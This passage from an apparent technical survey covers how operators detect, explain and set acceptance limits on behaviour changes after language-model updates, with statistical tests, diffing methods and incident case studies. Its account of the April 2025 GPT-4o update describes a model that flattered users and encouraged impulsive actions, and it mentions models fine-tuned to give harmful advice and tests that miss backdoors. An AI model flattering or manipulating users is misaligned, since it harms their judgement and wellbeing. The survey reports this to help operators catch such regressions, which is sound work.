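Gaikwad's remedy is to plant changes at known times in a test environment cut off from real users. The operator can then directly measure the detection delay and the miss rate, which is the share of planted changes that never set off an alarm. Both depend on the size of the change, so the operator should plant changes of several sizes. Some should arrive all at once, some should build up gradually, and some should come and go. The delay means little without the miss rate, because a monitor may quickly catch the most obvious tenth of changes and miss the rest. The operator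 should also report the false-alarm rate, because lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

Li ran such a test 60 times for each change, planting it at item 300 of a 1,200-item stream. On the first dataset, the median delay was 120 items for a large shift in the judge's scores, 370 for a stricter marking prompt, and 498 for the subtle change of version. With 200 reference cases, one of them rescored after every five items, the monitor detected the version change in all 60 runs. With 50 cases and one rescored after every 20 items, it detected the change in only four. An operator using the second set-up would have seen few alarms and had no way of knowing that it missed 93% of such changes.

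Operators of hosted models can test a monitor by changing the temperature or system prompt on a test copy of their own service, or by pointing the copy at a different model version, though they can't alter the provider's weights. Those who can run an open model can use the range of small changes in the TinyChange benchmark. With only 50 trials, a monitor that catches every planted change could still have a true miss rate as high as about 6% for changes of that kind.

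## Finding what changed and what caused it

An alarm means only that two sets of outputs differ. Before anyone can decide whether the difference is acceptable, the operator has to find the affected inputs, describe how the outputs differ, and work out which part of the system caused the change.

### The decision change rate

The operator can start by running the old and new versions on the same $n$ inputs, or by comparing the new version with saved decisions if the old one is gone. Usama and Qadir's count of changed decisions, divided by $n$, gives the decision change rate:

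$$\text{DCR} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : d_{\text{old}}(x_i) \neq d_{\text{new}}(x_i)\}$$

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) uses the same measure, under the name "flip rate", to quantify the effect of rewording a prompt. Computing the rate also produces a list of inputs to inspect, which is usually more useful than the rate itself.

The decision change rate alone does not show whether decisions got better or worse. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an operator replays 1,000 questions and 80 decisions change. Of these, 30 go from right to wrong, 40 go from wrong to right, and 10 go from one wrong answer to another. The decision change rate is 8%, the harmful change rate is 3%, and accuracy rises by one percentage point. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) separates these measures for this reason, and also subtracts the changes that occur when the same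 prompt is run again. If running the old version twice changes 30 decisions, the excess is 50 decisions, or 5 percentage points.

The subtraction corrects the total but doesn't show which of the 80 changes are noise. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models reading legal documents, 15 of one model's answers, covering eight items, changed between two set-ups. Answers to seven of those items also varied between repeats of an identical request. An operator should therefore repeat each listed input several times on both versions, where possible, before drawing strong conclusions from the change.

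Some changes in a model's multiple-choice answers also disappear when the model writes its answer out, which is the form users see. Usama and Qadir found that after ordinary fine-tuning of two open models, the written answer changed in 69–80% of the cases where the multiple-choice letter changed.

### Movement that an average hides

When OpenAI updated GPT-3 in 2022, its average score for matching reference answers rose by 3.8 points out of 100. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score improved on 21.2% of individual questions and worsened on 14%.

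Some of that movement could be noise. To separate the two, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrows the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient's score has moved by more than the imprecision of the questionnaire. Here each question takes the place of a patient. Each version answers it ten times at temperature 0.7, and $p_i$ is the share of correct answers to question $i$:

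$$\text{RCI}_i = \frac{p_i^{\text{new}} - p_i^{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}, \qquad \text{SEM} = \text{SD}(p)\sqrt{1-r}$$

$\text{SD}(p)$ is the standard deviation of the shares across questions. The reliability $r$ measures how well one half of the ten answers predicts the other half, corrected for using only half the answers at a time. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the Llama models, $S_{\text{diff}}$ was 0.085, so a question's share had to change by more than 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167, or at least two answers in ten. A question that went from four correct answers to seven would have an index of 0.3/0.085 = 3.5.

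Cacioli applied this to 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics.

| | Llama 3 → 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) → Qwen 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions reliably changed | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Subject in which more questions got worse than better | Physics | Law |

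In both updates, the small gain in accuracy was the difference between much larger gains and losses. Llama's update raised its average accuracy but made it worse at physics, so a physics tutor who upgraded because of the higher average would have got a worse assistant.

Many operators run each question only once, at temperature zero. For the Llama pair, this missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, or 42%. If a model's chance of giving the right answer rises from 60% to 100%, a single run at temperature zero will probably show the right answer both times. Single runs also flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) had not changed reliably.

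The 21% and 28% are rough figures. Cacioli uses one value of $S_{\text{diff}}$ for every question, which is too small for questions that a model gets right about half the time. If an unchanged model has a 50% chance on a question, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, and the index would count each such difference as a reliable change. The paper also gives two totals for Llama's changed questions, 426 and 591, and the larger would make the share 30%. However, noise is unlikely to explain most of the movement. Among the changed questions, the median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen. An operator who uses the index should run the old version twice and see how many "reliable" changes appear.

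### Describing a difference in words

Few people can read several hundred changed answers and say what they have in common. Several methods use a language model to suggest common features, then test those suggestions on answers the model has not seen.

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4o small batches of paired answers and asked for scales on which they differed, such as formal to friendly. Two other models judged further pairs on each scale, seeing every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first answer would cancel out. The researchers dropped scales on which the judges barely agreed or the models hardly differed, then looked for more differences in the pairs that the remaining scales failed to tell apart. In a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, VibeCheck found most of the differences that 200 human annotators had reported. It missed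 that ChatGPT may invent facts, which is probably the difference an operator would most want to know about.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. One model reads about 20 pairs of answers on a topic and describes how the versions differ. A second model receives the description and one new answer at a time, and rates which version the answer fits without being told which version wrote it. The description passes if these ratings separate the versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. The table shows how often descriptions failed.

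| Change to the model | Prompts about personality and values (135 descriptions) | Sentence openings about people and other subjects (50 descriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 20% failed | 49% failed |
| Editing ten facts | 70% failed | 25% failed |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 100% failed | 80% failed |

The 100% is reassuring, because removing knowledge of Harry Potter should not alter a model's values, and the test rejected every claim that it had. The second column shows that the same change had side effects elsewhere, making the model's sentence completions vaguer and less accurate. Whether a method finds a difference depends heavily on the prompts.

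The descriptions can reveal changes that nobody would have thought to test for. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model began to describe entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change. But descriptions can pass without being very accurate. For the edited model, those that passed on the personality prompts ranked a random pair of answers correctly only 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can also pass because one part of it is right, so Pope and colleagues warn against reading every clause as an accurate account of why the models differ.

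Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, report two numbers for each description. A judge looks at fresh pairs of answers and decides which version, if either, shows the described behaviour more strongly:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where the behaviour appears}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where the predicted version shows it more}}{\text{pairs where the behaviour appears}}$$

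For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, "significantly shorter" answers had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, while unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. A combined score used in earlier work, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), is 0.73 for shortness and 0.03 for harmful advice, so sorting by that score would put the dangerous change near the bottom.

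When a description names something countable, the operator should count it. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the method suggested that the newer one used more tables. A simple text search confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented.

They also tested a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. Neither of the two methods they compared found this, because the model never stated the assumption in its responses to their 1,000 prompts. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) uses such access to compare the internal features of two models, which an operator of a hosted model can't do.

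Another approach describes the affected inputs instead of the answers. Eyuboglu and colleagues group similar inputs on which performance changed in similar ways. Software suggests a name for each group, and a person labels a few examples to check that the name fits. Across updates to three image-tagging services, they found 63 cases in which a service got significantly worse on some group. Google's service improved overall but lost 17.7 percentage points at recognising people in black-and-white photographs, which would matter to a newspaper with an old archive. However, the groups together explained only 5% to 17% of the variation in how performance changed from image to image, so an operator shouldn't treat such a list as complete.

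*Insights Generator* (2026) applies the same idea to records of agents' actions. One agent reads a sample of the records and proposes patterns, which the system then checks across the whole collection.

### Why the change itself needs explaining

Even a good description of a behavioural change doesn't identify its cause. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that the usual tools for explaining models can't identify it either, because they explain one version at a time. In their invented example, a medical assistant correctly tells users to seek urgent help in 85% of emergencies. Fine-tuning raises this to 90%, and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%. An analysis of the final version might show that words such as "mild" and "wait" strongly influence its answers, but they may have had the same influence before the prompt changed.

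Explaining both versions and comparing the results is better, but the comparison may find a difference unrelated to the lost advice. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore want an explanation to pass further tests. A placebo, such as an unrelated update, should not produce the same internal difference, and reversing the supposed cause should restore the old behaviour. Kaplan's comparison model, fine-tuned on sound medical advice, was a placebo control.

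Many of the tools they discuss require access to the model's weights, but the two tests don't if the operator applies them to whole components. An operator can add a harmless line to the system prompt as a placebo, or remove a suspect line and see whether the urgent advice returns.

### Finding the cause by elimination

The measuring procedure is the easiest possible cause to rule out, because the operator only has to check whether the judge's marks on the reference cases have shifted. When an alarm on those cases and an alarm about the system come close together, Li proposes attributing the system alarm to the judge if the reference-case alarm comes before it or within a fixed number of items after it. With a window of 300 items, this rule was right in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter marking prompt had contaminated the scores. The rule can't identify a real change in the system that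 coincides with a change in the judge, so the operator has to check the system again once the judge is fixed.

Replaying old inputs rules out a shift in traffic. The replay should include everything the model received the first time, such as retrieved documents, tool results and notes from memory. If the system behaves as before with the recorded documents but not with freshly retrieved ones, the cause is in retrieval.

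If the replay still shows a change, the operator can restore one component at a time: the old system prompt, then the old settings, then the old model version if the provider still offers it. This can mislead when two changes interact. Suppose an operator changed both the prompt and the model, and measures the share of tasks completed in all four combinations (again with invented figures):

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
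|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 79% |
| New model | 82% | 72% |

An operator who tested each change separately before release would have seen 79% and 82%, and would probably have approved both. Restoring either the old prompt or the old model in the faulty system seems to fix most of the problem. Only the full table shows that the new prompt and the new model work badly together.

When operators can't restore an earlier version of a component, they can still narrow down the cause of a change by comparing endpoints. If tasks fail in a chat product but the same tasks work through the API, the cause is probably in the product's own software. If an open-weight model's behaviour has changed at one provider but not at another, the cause is more likely to be the serving software or the precision of the weights than the published model.

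### The Claude Code quality reports

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, shows how hard it can be to find a cause by elimination, even for a company that controls every component. Users complained for weeks that its coding agent had got worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| In effect | Change | Affected | How Anthropic found it |
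|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten waits | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | User complaints |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once | Sessions on the same models that had been idle for over an hour | User reports, then more than a week of tracing |
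| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Removing prompt lines and rerunning a broader set of tests |

Two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. Each affected different users, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. An operator who compared average quality in March and April would have mixed the effects of all three.

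Comparing endpoints narrowed the search to the software around the model, because Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API and the software that runs the models were unaffected. In the 2025 incident, by contrast, the bugs Anthropic found were in the infrastructure, so restoring an old prompt would not have helped.

Internal checks failed to prevent each problem for a different reason. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent, but the company misjudged whether users would accept this in exchange for shorter waits. The bug went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public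 version.

Weeks of testing the word limits showed no problems. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using more tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company reverted the change. Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, as in the invented table above.

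The strength of the evidence varies across the three causes. Anthropic tested the prompt line directly by removing it. For the bug, the mechanism fits the symptoms, since a model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning will seem forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The case for the reasoning setting rests mostly on complaints and the known drawbacks of less reasoning. Anthropic doesn't report how much the first two changes affected quality in actual use, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

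### Opposite results from a pinned version

An outside researcher has much less to work with. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, ran one protocol twice, a month apart, on a dated version of GPT-4o and got opposite results.

In the experiment, an agent chose among 11 ways of prompting a model, GPT-4o judged whether each result beat a standard one, and the agent came to favour the winners. Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones. If $\mathbf{w}_V$ lists the agent's preferences after training on visual tasks alone, and $\mathbf{w}_{T\to V}$ lists them after training on text tasks first, the carry-over is

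$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{T\to V} - \mathbf{w}_V \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_V \rVert}$$

In May 2026, $\gamma$ averaged 1.18 over eight runs and was never below 0.73. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight. Liu had checked that the protocol and version name were the same, and concluded that a silent update to GPT-4o was the only plausible explanation.

Something changed, since chance can't plausibly produce a gap like this, but the results don't show that OpenAI changed the model. Liu reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, which could have sent the requests to a different model or altered the replies. The exact zeros are also suspicious. Even a judge picking winners at random would leave the agent with somewhat different preferences each time, so identical preferences in every run suggest that they never changed, as would happen if the agent's software couldn't read the verdicts.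 In the same paper, Liu excluded another all-zero GPT-4o result as a data artefact.

On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment through a second intermediary, requesting the same version, and the effect returned in all ten runs. If OpenAI had updated the model, it must have reversed the update within weeks or served different models through the two intermediaries. A fault at the first intermediary or in the June set-up would explain the results at least as well. The paper calls the repeat a replication on OpenAI's official interface, but says elsewhere that nobody attempted such a replication.

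Liu could have separated these explanations by running the protocol on the same day through both intermediaries and OpenAI's own endpoint while the zeros were still appearing. Saved raw replies would show whether GPT-4o's verdicts had changed or had only become unreadable. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores providers on how well they disclose changes, including whether each response carries a fingerprint or version identifier. Identifiers recorded in both months would be better evidence than the version name in the request, although an intermediary could alter the identifiers too.

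## Setting limits on acceptable change

Once an operator knows what changed and has a good idea of the cause, someone has to decide whether the change is acceptable. People often make that decision after seeing the results, with a release waiting or customers complaining, and by then it is easy to argue that any particular change is small. Writing down the limits beforehand makes that argument harder.

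### What a limit has to state

"Quality must not fall noticeably" is too vague to use as a limit, because two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the system had breached it. The table gives a usable limit for an invented customer-support assistant.

| What the limit states | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Share of billing questions answered correctly, as marked by a fixed judge |
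| Direction | A fall |
| Size | No more than 2 percentage points below the January baseline |
| Users or inputs covered | All customers, and separately those who write in Spanish |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Who decides | The head of support, who did not build the update |
| Action on a breach | Return to the previous version within a day |

Different kinds of change need different kinds of limit. Some are never allowed, such as showing one customer another customer's records. Some are allowed within a tolerance, such as slightly longer answers. Others are the reason for the update, and for these the operator needs evidence that the improvement is real.

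Testing alone can't establish that something never happens. If 3,000 probes produce no leaked records, the true leak rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, or 1,000 leaks in a million requests. The operator should therefore treat a single confirmed leak as a breach, and use ordinary software to block the assistant's access to other customers' records.

### A test that ignores small changes

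For changes that are allowed within a tolerance, the obvious idea is a test that stays quiet until the change is too big. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built one. A scoring program gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1, for toxicity say, and the test compares the distribution of marks for the old version, $P$, with that for the new version, $P'$. The null hypothesis is that the distance between them is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$:

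$$H_0: D(P, P') \le \epsilon, \qquad D(P,P') = \sup_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(b) - \varphi(b')\right]$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the marks of an old and a new answer. The function $\varphi$ is a small neural network, with outputs between −½ and ½, that re-scores the marks to separate the two versions as well as possible.

The test accumulates evidence as a gambler's wealth, like the e-values used in continuous monitoring. Each prompt multiplies the wealth by the betting score

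$$S = \frac{1 + \varphi(b) - \varphi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

with the alarm again at $20 for a 5% false-alarm limit. If the distance really is at most $\epsilon$, the top of the fraction averages at most $1 + \epsilon$, which is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The network learns only from earlier prompts. If $\varphi(b) = 0.3$ and $\varphi(b') = 0.1$, the wealth grows by 20% at $\epsilon = 0$ but only 11% at $\epsilon = 0.076$. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ turns the method into a test for any change at all in the marks.

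Richter and colleagues first tried that strict version on toxicity. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered copies of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama copies closest to the original in almost 80% of trials. When they compared a model with itself, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

To choose a tolerance above zero, they measured the effect of changes they considered harmless. Running the same Llama model with different sampling settings produced a distance of 0.0038 in toxicity. They then fine-tuned the model on five groups of ordinary tasks. With the tolerance $\epsilon$ set to 0.0038, the test flagged all five resulting models in every trial. One of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and spotting stereotypes, had become more toxic than a Llama model deliberately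 tuned to refuse less.

For translation into Spanish and French, the limit $\epsilon$ was 0.0072, the distance between Llama with plain prompts and Llama with a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised Llama's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. A different model, Aya-23-8B, translated better, with a score of 0.297, but the test still flagged it in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. The distance doesn't distinguish improvement from decline, so an operator who minds only a decline needs a different test.

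Calibrating on harmless variants is a sensible way to give $\epsilon$ a meaning, but somebody still has to judge which variants are harmless. Two changes of the same size can also differ considerably in severity. Because $\varphi$ always changes by less than 1, a change confined to 0.5% of answers moves the distance by less than 0.005, however harmful those answers become. Such a change would pass at the tolerance from the translation experiment. Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss isolated changes such as backdoors, and they leave open how to set tolerances for several behaviours at once.

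The main risk is misinterpreting a failure to reject. The test starts from the assumption that the change is acceptable and measures the evidence against it, so a failure to reject may only mean that there was too little evidence. Each prompt can at most double the gambler's wealth, so after four prompts the gambler has less than $16 and no model could have failed, however toxic.

### Showing that a change is small enough

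To show that a change is acceptable, the operator has to assume that it is too large and collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. A non-inferiority test does this in one direction, with the null hypothesis that the new version is worse by at least the tolerance. An equivalence test does it in both directions, for behaviour that should neither rise nor fall by much.

Suppose an agent completed 92% of its tasks before an update and 91% after it, and the operator's tolerance is 2 percentage points.

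| Independent runs per version | Ordinary test for any change | 90% interval for the change, in points | Shown to be within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | p = 0.42, no change detected | −3.1 to +1.1 | No |
| 10,000 | p = 0.01, change detected | −1.65 to −0.35 | Yes |

With 1,000 runs, the operator can't tell the versions apart, but also can't rule out a fall of 3 points. With 10,000 runs, the operator knows that the agent has become slightly worse, but that the loss is within the limit. Only the second result supports a release. The interval is set at 90% because an equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the interval. A non-inferiority test uses only the lower end.

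The interval comes from the standard error of the difference, which for 1,000 runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{1000} + \frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{1000}} = 0.0125$$

or 1.25 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of 2.05 points on either side. If the true loss is 1 point, the operator needs about 9,600 runs per version for an 80% chance of passing.

A comparison needs fewer tasks when both versions run on the same ones, because tasks on which they get the same result add no noise to the difference in success rates. If 3% of tasks go from success to failure and 2% go the other way, about 3,100 tasks are enough.

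### Limits for each group of users

An average can stay within its limit while results for one language, customer or type of question get much worse. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, therefore set a tolerance for each of these groups, which they call slices. The operator freezes a single candidate version, runs it and the current version on the same fresh examples, and releases the candidate only if it passes a non-inferiority test on every slice; otherwise, the operator keeps the current version.

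They compared this gate with two looser ones in a simulation where one slice got worse by 0.022, against a tolerance of 0.02, and all the others improved. Each slice had 512 examples. The table shows how often each gate released this harmful update in 20,000 trials.

| Rule for release | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured fall is within the tolerance on every slice | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
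| No slice has a statistically significant fall beyond the tolerance | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every slice passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The middle rule resembles common practice and performs by far the worst. It gets even worse as the operator checks more slices, because the usual correction for multiple tests makes a significant fall harder to detect. The non-inferiority gate needs no such correction, because a harmful update has to pass on every slice, including the one it damaged, where it has at most a 5% chance of passing.

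The gate also rejects good updates. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, treating each digit as a slice with a tolerance of 3 points. Further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but their gate rejected every candidate. They had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit, and their test used a worst-case bound that assumes very little about the data. With 36 examples, that bound has a margin of error of about 41 points at the 5% level, so a candidate could have passed only by improving enormously. An operator with many slices and few examples should calculate the margin before running the test. Most of the evidence for the method comes from simulations, and Zhang and colleagues have not tried it on large language models.

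### Negative flips

Even a limit on every slice permits the new version to fail on questions that the old one answered correctly, as long as it makes up for them elsewhere. Such a question is called a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example: asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. They define the negative flip rate as

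$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new version wrong} \mid \text{old version right})$$

People may have good reason to reject a more accurate version because of negative flips. Suppose an assistant gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and its 100 errors are all on tax questions, which staff have learned to check by hand. An update cuts the errors to 70, of which 30 are on tax and 40 are on questions that nobody checks. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, but the number of errors that reach customers has gone from none to 40. The negative flip rate is 40/900, or 4.4%. (Some people divide by all the questions, which gives 4%, so the limit should state which figure it uses.)

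*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that negative flips can also disrupt software that processes the answers. Negative flips can occur even when the model does not change. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures those that follow when an operator replaces only the software that retrieves documents.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, looked for negative flips in updates to commercial models by having successive models judge, with the same prompt, how relevant a passage was to a search query. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 raised exact agreement with human judges from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of queries and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another, but the newer model got 5.7% of the older one's correct judgements wrong. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered agreement from 55.8% to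 35.6% on the first set. With a different prompt, the same move raised it from 39.0% to 45.1%. One operator's system may therefore comfortably meet a limit that another's fails, even if both use the same model, because their instructions differ.

Some researchers train models under a limit on the negative flip rate, which *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes as either zero or a given constant. Zero is rarely a realistic limit for a deployed language model. Re-batching alone changed 4.0–6.8% of final answers to maths problems in the null tests described earlier, and some of those changes will be from right to wrong. The operator should first measure the rate between two runs of the unchanged system, then set the limit above it.

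### Marking only the disagreements

Non-inferiority tests and negative flip rates both need somebody to decide which answers are correct, and with human markers that soon becomes the main cost. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces it with a simple observation. If two versions make the same decision on an input, that input can't contribute to any difference in accuracy between them. So if they disagree on a share $\rho$ of the traffic, the fall in accuracy $\Delta$ satisfies

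$$|\Delta| \le \rho$$

and the operator can measure $\rho$ without knowing any correct answers.

The resulting method, DISCERN, runs both versions on the same live requests and keeps an anytime-valid upper bound on $\rho$. If the tolerance is 1 percentage point and the bound drops below 1%, DISCERN certifies the update without any marking. If the versions disagree too often for that, people mark a random sample of the disagreements. Each marked case is weighted to account for the unmarked ones, so if the operator marks one disagreement in four, each counts four times.

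DISCERN can return two verdicts. "Safe" means that accuracy has fallen by less than the tolerance, and "regression" means that it has fallen at all. With a tolerance of 1 point, an update that loses half a point meets both definitions, and the operator gets whichever verdict the evidence supports first. Operators who use this method should therefore specify in the limit whether a small but certain loss blocks the release.

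Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models. With a 1-point tolerance, 56% of the acceptable updates passed without marking. Those with more disagreement needed a median of 327 marked cases, compared with 2,906 when the operator marks ordinary traffic. In the main set of tests, DISCERN caught 651 of the 660 cases where accuracy had fallen by at least 2 points, and it raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

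Most of these pairs were simple classifiers. The 70 pairs of language models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and did only sentiment and news-topic classification. DISCERN caught about 92% of the larger falls in those pairs. The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers that a judge has to grade. It also fails if the choice of cases to mark depends on how they turned out, for instance if staff mark the answers that customers complained about. When traffic changed in sudden bursts, the 95% intervals missed the true value in 15.9% of trials, although restarting the calculation every 2,000 requests reduced this to 6.5%. Usama and Qadir note that an update meant to change many decisions can never pass on low disagreement alone.

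### Checking that an improvement is real

An update can pass every test so far without improving the system. In *BRIDGE*, an October 2026 preprint, Sunaryono studies what he calls false improvements, which are updates that score better on the data used to select them but no better on data set aside. These are common because teams try many candidates, keep the one with the highest score, and then cite that score as proof of improvement, even though it usually reflects luck as well as quality.

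Sunaryono compared his acceptance gate with a rule that accepts any measured gain. Across five collections of classification tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates accepted under that rule were false improvements. The share was 38% to 64% when the measured gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% when it was above 2 points.

The BRIDGE gate splits the labelled data into three parts. It picks the best candidate using two of them, tests that candidate on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times to see how much the gain could vary, and accepts the update only if 95% of the resampled gains exceed 0.005 (half a percentage point). The share of false improvements fell to between 0% and 1.7%.

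BRIDGE also rejected many good updates. On 11 datasets that Sunaryono had not used in development, accepting every gain delivered 59.5 worthwhile updates per 100 decisions, while BRIDGE delivered 24.9. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the details of the gate. Reserving part of the data for a final test gave false-improvement rates of 1.3% or 3.2% on those datasets, depending on the split, compared with 1.1% for BRIDGE, though this simpler method let through fewer good updates than BRIDGE did.

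These experiments all used classifiers on tabular data, so we shouldn't expect the same percentages for language models. But the same problem arises when an operator tries 50 system prompts on one test set and keeps the best.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed a multi-stage review.

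OpenAI's tests of capability and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to stop a launch. No release test measured sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

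Some expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against good test results and happy trial users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had said that it disapproved of an increase in sycophancy, but it had not specified how to measure sycophancy, how large an increase was acceptable, or what to do if an increase exceeded that size. The update therefore broke no limit. The user trial was also a poor safeguard against sycophancy. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. Users who are again asked what they like will tend to approve of whatever that training produced.

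The sycophancy test that OpenAI added afterwards addresses a known fault, but not behaviours that nobody has listed. To catch those, an operator also needs a broader rule that requires staff to compare the old and new versions on a wide set of probes that have no preferred result, and a named person to explain or accept any large difference before release. Such a comparison might well have shown that GPT-4o had begun to agree with people more, although nobody has published one. Updates meant to alter a model's personality will also always produce many differences to review.

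OpenAI also gave human judgement more weight by committing to block releases over behaviour problems based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. Qualitative signals such as testers' unease make the limit less precise because they have no numerical threshold. But in April 2025 testers' unease was the only warning, and a limit can account for such concerns by naming the people whose objection is enough to delay a release.

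### Whose preferences set the limit

The users who tried the April update liked it, but OpenAI later decided that it should not have released it. A limit based on what users prefer in the moment can therefore differ from one based on what is good for them, and both can differ from one based on what suits the company. Users also want different things. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that a single default couldn't capture every preference.

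Averaging users' preferences isn't enough to decide whether a change is acceptable, because the average can rise while some users become worse off. If an update improves results by 1 point for 90% of users and worsens them by 8 points for the rest, the average rises by 0.1 points. The update would pass a limit on the average but fail a limit applied to each group. Someone has to decide which groups get their own limit, and groups that nobody thought to separate have no protection.

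Sunaryono's medical tasks show how much can turn on one such choice. He counted a correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. By that measure, none of the 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted was a false improvement. Per 1,000 patients, they flagged an average of 90.9 more people correctly and 197.0 more wrongly, for a net gain of

$$90.9 - \frac{197.0}{4} = 41.7$$

The number of patients flagged rose from 98 to 386. A clinic that could not follow up so many might consider a correct flag worth only two false alarms. The same updates, with the same statistical evidence, would then score 90.9 − 98.5 = −7.6, a loss.

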